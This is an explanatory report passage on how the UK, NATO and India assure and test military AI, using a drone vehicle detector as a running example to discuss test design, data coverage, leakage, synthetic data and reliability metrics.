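These statements rely largely on the senior officers, each of whom must make sure that every AI project in their organisation has appropriate assurance. When a research body hands the drone over to the Army, the research body's officer checks that the Army has proper lines of accountability, and the Army's officer must understand and accept the risk. If the detector comes from another country, the officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy, which requires a separate statement of assurance.

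The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork*, published in October 2025, summarises the first round of statements. It lists 17 organisations that had nominated a senior officer, from the Royal Navy to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The ministry says its implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. The greatest difficulty across all the statements was finding enough suitably qualified and experienced people.

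The reported shortage of skilled staff is fairly believable, because an organisation has little reason to invent one, except perhaps to ask for money. The Ministry of Defence also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but the public summary gives no figures that would let anyone check this, such as the number of systems at each risk rating or the number of projects that an approver refused or withdrew. The summary ends with a call to act on "the report's recommendations" but doesn't list them.

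### Who tests the system

The officers who prepare the statements make sure that procedures exist and that serious risks reach senior people. The Ministry of Defence describes their role as strategic and states that they "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems". An AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which had met ten times by October 2025, advises on policy and reviews case studies.

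Several groups do the testing. Developers test the detector as they build it, and a separate team then uses its own data to verify it. Trials units must also follow JSP 936. The directive names no central test office comparable to the American DOT&E, and it makes nobody responsible for certifying AI-enabled systems in general. The nearest thing to a final judgement is the risk owner's decision that the evidence is adequate.

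*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines who does this work in practice, drawing on published guidance and interviews with 15 people from government and industry between August and October 2025. The ministry has its own Experimentation and Trials Unit for tests in realistic environments. The defence company QinetiQ runs test and evaluation at 16 of the ministry's sites under a long-term agreement. Several interviewees called outside firms "critical", because the ministry lacks the skills and resources to do all the assurance itself.

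Interviewees called defence's ability to assure AI "nascent" and "not mature", but saw "pockets of excellence" in its assessment of technology more generally. One said colleagues regard assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than delivery. The 15 interviews also covered policing and the intelligence agencies, so only some of them concern defence. The comments are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit well with what the senior officers reported about skills.

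The intelligence agencies adopted AI earlier than defence, when hardly any firms offered assurance, and built up their own staff instead. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, released one of its tools, Bailo, to the public. Bailo stores models with their model cards, and each card goes through one technical and one policy review. Defence has a harder task because it is much larger and its governance is more fragmented.

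One government interviewee hoped for a system in which the government sets the criteria and thresholds, outside firms assure the product against them, and the government then validates the result. Karner and colleagues also recommend certification schemes for the firms that provide assurance. Without such schemes, a project team that lacks the expertise to test a detector may also lack the expertise to choose a good tester.

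### The AI Model Arena

Before any of this testing, the ministry has to choose a product. Suppliers usually compete with written proposals, and a buyer who knows little about AI may struggle to judge from a proposal how well a detector works. To address this, the Defence AI Centre developed a shared testing platform, the AI Model Arena, with the British AI company Advai and a government investment fund. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it in November 2025. The platform grew out of an earlier Royal Navy project in which the ministry first tested models from several suppliers side by side. According to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the arena went live in March 2026.

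Suppliers submit their models, and the platform can assess up to 100 at a time on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers get feedback to help them improve, and the most promising models go forward to procurement teams. The ministry leaves more comprehensive testing to later stages, before deployment. On the three-grade scale, these four properties count as tested, but only for the model by itself. The platform cannot test whether the detector still works on the drone, or whether an analyst notices its mistakes.

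The Ministry of Defence nonetheless expects the arena to "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time, which is hard to reconcile with its role as a first filter. Picking the highest of many scores also tends to overstate the winner's performance. Suppose 100 detectors all truly find 90 per cent of vehicles, and each is tested on 400 vehicles. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner would appear to find nearly 94 per cent. The effect is smaller in practice because all the models are tested on the same pictures and tend to fail on the same ones. Still, a buyer should expect the winner to do a little worse next time, and should test it again on new data.

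A competition that opened in September 2026 follows roughly this course. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a tender notice, invites suppliers of object detection software for autonomous drones that operate over land as part of a swarm. It sets out three stages, with indicative dates:

- In Stage 1, from 16 September to 11 October, suppliers run their models against a military object detection task.
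- In Stage 2, from 14 to 30 October, the remaining suppliers work with military users and with increasingly representative data. Evaluation starts when this stage ends.
- In Stage 3, early in 2027, the selected suppliers develop their models rapidly and show whether they are suited to further joint work with the ministry.

The first two stages are only three days apart, which suggests the ministry expects to sort the entries quickly. A conventional trial with aircraft and crews would take far longer. The notice promises suppliers feedback on how their models performed, but does not mention publishing scores or a pass mark. It also does not mention the ethical risk rating, although swarming drones that detect military objects seem likely candidates for special attention. The ministry describes the aim of this phase as a baseline for experiments, so a winning supplier will still be some way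 from having an approved system.

CSIS supports the arena but finds that it is not permanent and has no published forward plan for suppliers to work to. There is also no defined process for using its results in monitoring after a system enters service. If the winning detector found 92 per cent of vehicles in the arena, for example, CSIS would have the Defence AI Centre record that figure on the model card as a baseline, and a lower rate in service would trigger a new evaluation.

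### The critics and the ministry's answers

In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a review of how JSP 936 could work in practice. According to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they examined the directive's requirements and grouped the difficulties into eight areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. They conclude that the directive is a sound basis for governance, but that implementing it needs better methods, more guidance and stronger organisations. Their review is based on the directive's text, so it can show where teams are likely to struggle but not how often they do.

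The ministry hardly disputes any of this. It said much the same in its 2024 cover note, and in its October 2025 report it accepts that turning policy into guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task". The disagreement is mostly about pace, because a team buying a detector today already needs to know how many flights count as adequate evidence.

Other critics question how much outsiders, and even the ministry, can see of its use of AI. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports a reply to a freedom of information request, which showed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify information from AI. JSP 936 requires staff to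 label any document they made with the help of AI, and its own foreword carries such a label. Without a central record, however, the ministry cannot easily tell how often staff follow the rule. The reply does not prove that they break it, and the directive exempts low-risk office tools.

JSP 936 requires staff to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate" after fielding. The most practical criticism, from CSIS, is that the ministry has not turned this duty into concrete contract terms. Its standard conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and were not written for training data or for model weights, the parameters that training produces. If the drone's manufacturer does not share its training pictures, the ministry may never learn why the detector fails over snow. The directive is weak here too, because under it contracts only "should consider" access to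 data, algorithms and models.

Defence minister Luke Pollard said in a written answer in October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), that the government requires AI from outside suppliers to meet the same standards and give the same level of assurance as the ministry's own. That is the right standard, but a buyer who cannot inspect the data will find it hard to enforce. In its report that month, the ministry acknowledged a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms and encouraged the senior officers to work on them with commercial staff.

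Since then, the ministry has put more emphasis on speed. In June 2026 its leaders sent all staff an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), which introduced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, the sponsor of the September drone competition. They promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI and planned to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Such a service could ease the shortage of testers. But the ministry's directive makes compliance depend on how and where a system is used, and a general evaluation cannot determine how many school buses a vehicle detector is allowed to mark. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new government had "doubled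 down" on these ambitions.

The ministry has also sped up purchasing. In April 2026 it opened a three-month fast-track route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products. CSIS compares this with an earlier average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million. The shorter timeline suits software, which may be out of date within a year. But a drone team that signs after three months has to get monitoring duties and data rights into that first contract, because the supplier will have little reason to grant them later.

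## NATO's certification standard and India's ETAI framework

The American and British drone teams can read most of the rules that apply to them. NATO and India have published their principles, but outsiders know much less about the tests for whether systems meet them. NATO promised a certification standard for responsible AI by the end of 2023 but appears not to have finished it. India launched its ETAI framework in 2024 with criteria for evaluators to use, but officials have described them only in general terms.

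### A standard due in 2023

On 13 October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose first task was to write the certification standard. Each member country nominates one person from government, academia, industry or civil society. The Board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard and had until the end of that year to finish it (NATO, 2023). The standard was meant to turn the alliance's principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, and to help companies as well as public institutions.

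NATO describes the planned document as a "process standard", which governs how people develop a system, whereas a product standard sets what the finished system must achieve. For example, a process standard could require the drone's manufacturer to test the detector on pictures kept out of training and record the result. A detector that finds 93 per cent of vehicles and one that finds 60 per cent could then both pass if their makers had tested them properly and recorded the results.

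NATO had the same reason as the Toolkit's designers not to set a fixed error rate, since it was trying out AI in fields as different as cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis. But the buyer of a certified system would still have to decide whether 60 per cent is enough.

The deadline passed, apparently without a standard. Nguyen (2024), *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a set of slides from NATO headquarters, still listed standards, assessments and toolkits as the Board's tasks in May 2024 and mentioned no finished standard. The slides also describe the technology as developing faster than the rules and standards for it, a general problem that may have contributed to the delay. In November 2024 the UK's JSP 936 described the standard as still in development.

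NATO does not appear to have announced completing the standard since then. In a commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, probably written in 2026, McDermid says NATO is still developing the certification framework. McDermid also says NATO has no overarching standard for monitoring whether its members mitigate bias in military AI. An outside commentator might not know about an internal document, but a finished, secret standard seems unlikely because NATO meant it partly for industry, and companies would have to see the standard to follow it.

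### What NATO can certify

The Board's authority covers the "NATO Enterprise", meaning the alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies. Project owners there periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and staff are to ensure compliance with the standard "once issued". If a NATO command used the drone's detector to search satellite pictures, its project owner would fill in the self-assessment. The British Army would follow JSP 936 if it bought the same detector, and the UK could choose whether to use the Board's tools, which NATO offers to member countries.

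This division explains the "and/or" in the reliability principle, which refers to "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". A member can satisfy the principle through its national procedures alone, if it has established them. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general certificate for AI-enabled systems. Either country could cite the drone's airworthiness approval, but that approval does not have to show whether the detector confuses buses with tanks.

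In its 2021 strategy, NATO committed to carrying out risk or impact assessments before it deploys AI. It also urged members to develop security certification requirements, such as audits that "stress-test" a system against attack, but set no date for them.

A common standard would be most useful when countries fight together. If every pair of NATO's 32 members had to agree separately to accept each other's certificates, they would need 32 × 31/2, or 496, agreements. One shared standard could replace them all. Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's work on responsible AI, hoped for something similar. He told a conference around the end of October 2024 that the United States might not have to run a model through its own process if an ally had certified it through one aligned with the American process. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence,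 interagency* reports his remarks.

Accepting an ally's certificate could save considerable time, but the certificate is valid only for the operating domain it covers, however closely the two countries' procedures match. A Baltic country would also need to see the test conditions and results.

### The unpublished toolkit and the shared test sites

NATO has a version of the American Responsible AI Toolkit. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, August 2024) lists it among the Pentagon's joint projects. Johnson said his team and NATO started from the American version and matched it to NATO's principles and NATO's life cycle for AI projects. He told Breaking Defense that the NATO version is not public.

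The Pentagon put the original toolkit online from the beginning, and its questions are general, so the secrecy around NATO's version seems to protect little unless NATO added details about its own systems. The EU's European Defence Agency has been more open. Its public white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), includes a chapter on testing. It is unclear whether anyone still updates the NATO toolkit, since the American office that helped write it was short of Responsible AI staff in 2026.

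Like the original, the NATO toolkit presumably produces answers to questions more than measurements. NATO's plans for measurement are in its revised AI strategy of July 2024. According to the public summary, it aims for "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, the alliance's accelerator for defence innovation. The centres should be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and follows the principles under various technical, procedural and operational conditions. This could solve a problem for the drone team, because a country without snow could test its detector in a country that has plenty.

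In the same summary, NATO wrote that it needed to better understand which testers, laboratories and certification bodies existed and how mature they were. It would then develop a "baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certification. A recommendation is a more modest goal than a certification standard, and the summary mentions neither the standard nor the Review Board. NATO had planned in 2021 for AI test centres to develop best practices, so this work was still at an early stage nearly three years later.

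Physical testing may be further along than the certification paperwork. In 2026 the NATO Innovation Range in Latvia hosted a testing and demonstration event for drones. Flights at such a range could yield useful data on a detector, but certifying it would also require agreement on the pass criteria beforehand.

### What India has published about ETAI

India, by contrast, presented a complete framework at once. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, launched ETAI in New Delhi on 17 October 2024 with Samir Kamat, chairman of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm. Chauhan credited the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory, with developing the framework, according to IndiaAI.

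ETAI has two parts, a framework and a set of guidelines. The framework contains the five principles and criteria for judging whether a system meets them. The guidelines contain measures that developers should build into the "AI pipeline", the sequence of steps from collecting data to running the finished model. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* quotes the ministry as saying it offers developers and evaluators "a structured approach".

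The criteria do not appear to be public, and the description could fit very different documents. A criterion for reliability might be a number, such as finding 90 per cent of vehicles at a stated level of confidence, or a question, such as whether the developer has considered reliability.

The "risk-based" design is equally unclear. The term normally means that riskier uses face stricter requirements, so a vehicle detector that guides artillery would need more evidence than one that counts lorries at a depot. India's public accounts leave out who rates the risk, how many levels there are and what each level requires. The UK does publish who must approve a project at each risk rating.

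Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, said at the launch that the framework's principles, criteria and measures apply equally to sectors outside defence. This suggests the criteria are probably general, and unlikely to include military specifics such as a detection rate for vehicles under camouflage nets.

Even specialists seem to rely on press coverage of ETAI. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025), a paper from an Indian aerospace power think tank posted in July 2026, describes the framework in a few sentences and cites IndiaAI's news item as the source. No public report appears to name a system assessed under it.

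DRDO may have a second document that is closer to a test manual. In February 2026 Chandrika Kaushik, another DRDO director general, said the organisation had developed two frameworks (Lokmat Times, *Cannot afford to depend on AI models coming from abroad*, 2026). She described ETAI as a way to build resilience into AI-enabled systems, and the other as guidelines for validating and verifying AI. The second may be the guidelines launched alongside ETAI in 2024, or something newer.

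### Who would test an Indian drone

Varughese said that DRDO would play a key role in implementing ETAI. Kaushik told reporters that DRDO was adding AI to almost every solution it develops, wherever it has data to analyse. DRDO therefore writes the criteria and helps to apply them to many products that it develops itself.

This arrangement can work if the testers have their own data and are separate from the developers, as American and British rules provide. DRDO may well have similar rules, since it is a large organisation with many laboratories, but its officials did not mention any when they described the framework.

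India also trials equipment before buying it, which could give the drone a more independent test. Draft acquisition rules from February 2026 would have subject experts help oversee trials and settle what the services require, according to News On AIR (2026), the state broadcaster's news service. A machine-learning expert might ask, for instance, whether the trial ground too closely resembled the training images. The draft would also move some fast-track purchasing decisions for emerging technologies to lower levels of the hierarchy, where such experts may be scarcer. It is unclear whether the trials would use ETAI's criteria.

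Gowri's main criticism is that India lacks explicit, enforceable rules, although it has a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency to coordinate the work. Organisations rely on their internal practices and face no statutory penalty if they ignore the principles. Money and skilled people are also limited.

Gowri's point about penalties is weaker than it looks, because British and American rules on testing AI are also mostly internal policy. A ministry can enforce a policy without a new law by refusing to approve a system that lacks the required evidence. Gowri also gives no example of an Indian project that broke the principles and went ahead.

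If Gowri is right, a more serious problem is that India's defence and intelligence organisations each develop their AI in isolation. The army might report how many vehicles its detector finds, while the air force reports how many of its detector's identifications are correct, so nobody could tell which detector is better. Gowri proposes common standards for exchanging data, and repeated assessments after fielding to catch faults that the first tests missed. Human operators would stay closely involved at first, and systems would gain autonomy only as their performance justified it.

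### "Is developing" and "has developed"

India's statements to the UN suggest that ETAI may not have been finished when Chauhan launched it. In its *UNSG Submission*, a 2025 paper on military AI for the UN Secretary-General, India wrote that it "is developing" the framework and listed the same five principles. On 17 October 2025, exactly a year after the launch, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025) said India "has developed" it.

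Later statements kept the past tense. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN (2026) used it at the Conference on Disarmament in February, as did the member of parliament Kamaljeet Sehrawat before the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. However, IANS used "developing" in the headline of its report on her speech, *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

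The change of tense is weak evidence either way, because DRDO may have kept working on the criteria after the launch, or a diplomat may have copied a sentence from an older draft. None of these statements mentions a revised version, a completed assessment or a test result.

Human control is not one of ETAI's five headings. India told the UN in its 2025 submission that human judgement and oversight are "essential" in military AI, and repeated this in February 2026, but the submission puts that commitment in a separate paragraph from the framework. An evaluator who worked through the five headings might never check whether the drone's operator has time to reject a wrong box, unless a criterion under "safety" requires it.

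### Missing tests and secret tests

A ministry that publishes no test may not have one, or may be keeping it secret. NATO's certification standard seems not to exist, while its toolkit exists but is unpublished. India's ETAI criteria presumably exist, because senior officials launched them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they include methods of measurement.

If India has no such methods, an officer who must approve the drone would depend on ordinary field trials and the developer's own account. Two evaluators could then apply the same five principles to the same detector and reach opposite verdicts. DRDO would have to do the research to fix this, and publishing the existing framework would not help much.

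If the methods exist but are secret, the officer may have excellent evidence, but Parliament cannot check whether anyone applies the methods, and a foreign partner has no basis for trusting the result. A start-up also cannot design its detector to meet criteria it has not read, although the ministry could share them with bidders in confidence. On the scale used here, all five properties count as "stated only" until India publishes a method, even if its evaluators measure all five.

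Some secrecy is reasonable. If an enemy learned that evaluators had accepted a detector that misses vehicles more than two-thirds covered, it would cover its vehicles beyond that point. This is a good reason to hide results and perhaps thresholds, but not a good reason to hide the method. The United States publishes its manual on operational testing, and the UK publishes JSP 936, without revealing what any particular drone fails to detect.

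*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), recommends that states publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. Suppliers could then design for the requirements from the start instead of making expensive changes later. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom publishes general error rates, and doing so could help an enemy. A ministry could avoid this problem by publishing the testing protocol and giving the figures for each purchase only to bidders.

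## Choosing test conditions and test data

A testing protocol for the drone starts by listing where it flies, in what weather, at what height, and which vehicles are on the ground for it to find. Whoever chooses these conditions strongly influences the result, because the same detector can pass or fail depending on how much fog the testers include.

### Factors and levels

To turn the written description of the drone's operating domain into a test plan, engineers list the things that vary, called factors, and divide each into a few levels. The drone's factors might be terrain, weather, altitude (which sets the range to the target), type of vehicle, countermeasures such as camouflage, and sensor. If every drone carries the same camera, the sensor has only one level and can be left out.

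The full list of possible test conditions is usually far too long to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) names ten weather factors alone, including humidity, sun angle and visibility. With four levels each, those ten factors give about a million combinations (4¹⁰). Fifteen such factors would give about a billion and twenty about a trillion, the range the department expects for an autonomous system.

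Testers therefore have to leave factors out, with a reason for each omission. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025), which DOT&E supported, describes an experiment that can provide one. Researchers train a model from scratch without one combination of conditions, keep the rest of the training the same, and compare its performance on test pictures with and without that combination. For satellite pictures of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Season affected only the share found, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. The method is demanding because each omitted combination needs a newly trained model, and the results may differ for trucks seen from a drone.

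### Sixteen flights instead of 1,024

Suppose the drone team settles on five factors with four levels each. There are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, which is more than most teams could fly. But 16 flights are enough to include every *pair* of levels, such as fog with a tank, or a net at 400 metres:

| Terrain | Clear | Overcast | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 100 m, tank, no cover | 200 m, carrier, net | 300 m, lorry, branches | 400 m, launcher, paint |
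| Ploughed field | 200 m, lorry, paint | 100 m, launcher, branches | 400 m, tank, net | 300 m, carrier, no cover |
| Scrub | 300 m, launcher, net | 400 m, lorry, no cover | 100 m, carrier, paint | 200 m, tank, branches |
| Woodland edge | 400 m, carrier, branches | 300 m, tank, paint | 200 m, launcher, no cover | 100 m, lorry, net |

Each altitude appears once in every row and once in every column, and so does each vehicle and each kind of cover. Each altitude is also paired once with each vehicle and once with each kind of cover, and each vehicle is paired once with each kind of cover. Such a plan is called an orthogonal array. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* defines it as an array in which every combination of levels in a given number of columns appears equally often. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 in all. Each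 flight covers ten of these, so covering them all takes at least 16 flights, and this plan does it in 16 by covering each combination exactly once.

The plan can miss any fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. Suppose the detector fails on tanks under nets in fog. The plan includes a tank under branches in fog, a lorry under a net in fog, and a tank under a net in rain. All three flights could succeed. The 16 flights include only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels. Covering every combination of three would take 64 flights, and covering every combination of four would take 256.

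In ordinary software, the faults that pairwise testing would miss are a minority, though not always a small one. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) discuss 109 recalls of medical devices for which the records showed what had triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe a web server in which single values caused about 40 per cent of failures and pairs another 30 per cent, so pairwise testing could have missed the rest. NIST, the US standards institute, has not seen a failure that needed more than six factors.

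These figures may not fully apply to a vehicle detector, because they come from hand-written programs, where a given combination of settings usually either triggers the fault or doesn't. A detector that finds only 70 per cent of tanks in fog would still pass a test with a single tank 70 per cent of the time. (The number of repeats a test needs is covered under reliability.) A single level can also include very different conditions, since "fog" could mean visibility of 900 metres or of 90, and a plan can't reveal the effect of a factor that nobody listed. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that covering arrays, the family this plan belongs to, may not capture the range of a learned model's behaviour.

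A pairwise plan is therefore best as a first pass. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends first running large batches of cheap simulations to find the conditions under which the AI always succeeds, always fails, or has an uncertain outcome. Testers then use expensive live tests for the uncertain conditions. If the live results disagree with the simulation, they look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and run the batch again.

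### Measuring what a set of pictures covers

Testers can apply the same counting to pictures they already have, provided each picture has a record of its terrain, weather and so on. Cody, Lanus and colleagues set out the definition in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). The coverage of a data set *D* for combinations of *t* levels is

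CCₜ(*D*) = (combinations of *t* levels that appear in *D*) ÷ (all valid combinations of *t* levels)

The 16 flights cover 100 per cent of pairs and 25 per cent of threes. A second measure is the share of combinations in the test data that never appear in the training data. It is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data and 1 if they contain none. A high value means that the detector will meet many unfamiliar combinations of conditions.

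Lanus and Freeman report some evidence that such gaps matter. A model trained on pictures of aircraft in Southern California did worse on pictures from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern pictures did no worse on the southern ones. The northern pictures covered 10 per cent more of the southern pairs than the southern pictures covered of the northern pairs. In another experiment, a model retrained with a few pictures chosen to fill the gaps became more accurate than one retrained with the same number of random pictures.

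The measure records only whether a combination is present. One picture of a tank in fog therefore counts as much as a thousand, although a model that learns from examples may need the thousand.

The US Department of Defense and the UK Ministry of Defence both suggest ways to measure whether testing is adequate, but neither sets a pass mark. The US manual on operational testing gives two example criteria, which are the diversity of the test data and how well its combinations of features match those in the real environment. The UK ministry suggests measuring how much of the operating domain the tests covered and how much of the model's internal structure they exercised.

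### How much fog

Full coverage still leaves open how often each condition should appear. Suppose a detector classifies 99 per cent of pictures correctly in clear air and 70 per cent in fog. If a share *f* of the test pictures shows fog, its expected score is

99 × (1 − *f*) + 70 × *f* = 99 − 29*f* per cent

The same detector scores 96.1 per cent when 10 per cent of the test pictures are foggy and 84.5 per cent when half are. If the contract requires 90 per cent, the detector passes on any set in which less than about 31 per cent of the pictures are foggy. A supplier who picks the pictures can therefore decide whether the detector passes without falsifying anything.

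The pairwise plan also distorts the mix of conditions, because it puts fog in four flights out of 16 whatever the local climate. With that share of fog, this detector would be expected to score 91.75 per cent if it did as well in rain and under cloud as in clear air. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) describes an experiment with this effect, in which test sets that covered pairs, threes and fours could not reproduce the developer's quality figures because they spread the cases almost evenly over the categories, unlike the training data.

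The remedy is to report the two scores, 99 and 70, separately. A commander in a foggy region can then work out the rate to expect there, and a planner can decide to keep the drone on the ground. Where a contract needs a single score, the parties should agree on the mix of test conditions before the test. British teams have a rule that the high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data.

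### Keeping the data apart

The UK Ministry of Defence requires three separate sets of data. Developers use training data to fit the model and test data to judge when they have trained it enough. An independent team then uses verification data to check the result. American testers use "validation data" to mean the data that help developers tune the model, and "independent test data" to mean what the British call verification data. A supplier that sells to both countries could easily send the wrong set.

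Data can leak from one set to another even when no picture appears in both. If a drone's camera records 30 frames a second and developers shuffle the frames before splitting them, nearly identical images of the same truck may end up in both the training data and the test data. The detector is then scored on recognising a truck it has effectively seen before. The American ban on shared instances would not prevent this unless testers counted near-copies as the same instance. Splitting the frames by flight or by location is safer.

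British teams that divide a single collection should check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. This prevents a lopsided split, but video frames shuffled between the parts would easily pass the check. Collecting verification data separately, which the ministry prefers "where possible", gives better protection. Scores can also leak information, because a developer who receives one after every attempt can gradually adjust the model to a hidden test set. Under the American manual, the independent set grows over time, which helps if testers add new pictures faster than developers learn about the old ones.

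Verification data should also include edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operating domain. For the drone's 500-metre altitude limit, these could be flights at 490, 500 and 510 metres. The 16-flight plan stops at 400 metres, so the team would have to add them. The team must show that the detector performs acceptably inside the limit and that the system behaves safely beyond it.

### Four properties and a wrong label

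British developers should demonstrate four properties to show that their data are correct. The American guidebook lists similar checks for verification and validation.

| British property | What it means for the drone | Closest American check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The pictures show the intended task in the operating domain | Content relevant to the mission |
| Complete | They come from across the domain and reflect real distributions | Quantity that covers the whole mission |
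| Balanced | Rare vehicles appear often enough for the model to learn them | Representative statistics, no unwanted bias |
| Accurate | The camera matches the drone's, and the boxes and labels are right | Accurate labels that suit the mission |

The American list also covers formatting, deliberate poisoning of the data, and legal matters such as privacy and classification.

The requirements that data be "complete" and "balanced" can conflict. If rocket launchers are rare, a data set with realistic proportions may contain too few for the model to learn from, but adding many more can make it detect launchers that aren't there. The Department of Defense calls this "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures that contain none because their training data had too many giraffes. Developers can reasonably over-represent launchers in training, as long as the verification team knows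 the real proportions and reports false alarms.

Wrong labels distort the score. Suppose each picture has a yes-or-no label, 3 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time. It agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03, or about 96.1 per cent of cases. Perfect labels and 10 per cent fog give the same score, so the team can't tell from the score alone whether to fix the detector or the labels.

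Labelling errors that are not random can be worse, because they may make the detector look more accurate than it is. A person who labels pictures on a screen will probably overlook the same well-hidden tanks as the software, so the test will not count them as misses. For at least part of the test, the team should park vehicles at recorded positions and take the labels from those records.

### Scarce and synthetic data

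Armies seldom have thousands of pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle, let alone pictures of it in every kind of weather. The Department of Defense acknowledges that large, representative samples are hard to obtain, especially for combat against foreign adversaries. Scarcity also makes it harder to keep test data separate from training data, because each picture withheld for testing is one fewer for training.

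Developers can fill gaps with synthetic data, for example by altering real pictures, blending several of them or rendering scenes in a simulator. Both countries allow this, and the American independent test set may consist entirely of synthetic data. However, a detector may learn a quirk of the simulator. If the outlines of rendered tanks are all slightly too sharp, the detector may learn to identify tanks by their sharp outlines. It would then do well on other pictures from the same simulator and badly on real tanks. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore advises validating synthetic data from the AI's point of view, since a model can rely on features that a person would not notice.

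The Department of Defense suggests several checks on synthetic pictures, including principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a data set varies most. If real and synthetic pictures give very different results, the synthetic ones are probably flawed. Similar results are weaker evidence that the synthetic pictures are sound, because a model may rely on a detail too small to affect the main directions. Comparing the model's performance on the two kinds of picture is more informative. For example, if a detector finds 70 per cent of vehicles in real fog and 90 per cent in simulated fog, the simulated fog is too easy.

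Checking simulated fog requires some pictures taken in real fog. If a team has no real pictures of something, such as a vehicle an enemy has just built, it can check the simulator on similar vehicles and assume that the result carries over. A test report should identify results that depend on this assumption, and the American manual requires test plans to state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic.

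### Few numbers in the rules

The British paragraphs on data, edge cases and coverage set no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum coverage, a maximum share of wrong labels or a minimum number of pictures. The American manual has one limit that an auditor could check exactly: the independent test set may share no instances with the other sets. The only figure in the American guidebook's section on data preparation is the share of data that developers customarily set aside for testing, 10 to 30 per cent.

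That figure is common practice, but it guarantees little. A team that sets aside 20 per cent of 10,000 pictures has 2,000 for testing. If 1 per cent of those show fog, the team has only 20 pictures to judge how well the detector works in fog.

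## How reliability is measured

Suppose the detector finds the vehicle in all 20 of those foggy pictures. This doesn't prove that it works in fog, because a detector that misses one vehicle in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of the same perfect score. The score means little unless the team also states the level of confidence that the trials justify.

### Four outcomes

The detector either draws a box around an object or doesn't, and the object either is a military vehicle or isn't. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense arranges the four possible outcomes in a "confusion matrix". Here is one for a drone that flies over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles:

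| | Military vehicle | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 90 true positives | 198 false positives |
| No box | 10 false negatives | 9,702 true negatives |

Testers calculate several rates from these counts:

- Recall is the share of military vehicles that get a box: 90 ÷ 100, or 90 per cent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that get a box: 198 ÷ 9,900, or 2 per cent.
- Precision is the share of boxes that contain a military vehicle: 90 ÷ 288, or about 31 per cent.
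- Accuracy is the share of all objects that the detector handles correctly: 9,792 ÷ 10,000, or about 98 per cent.

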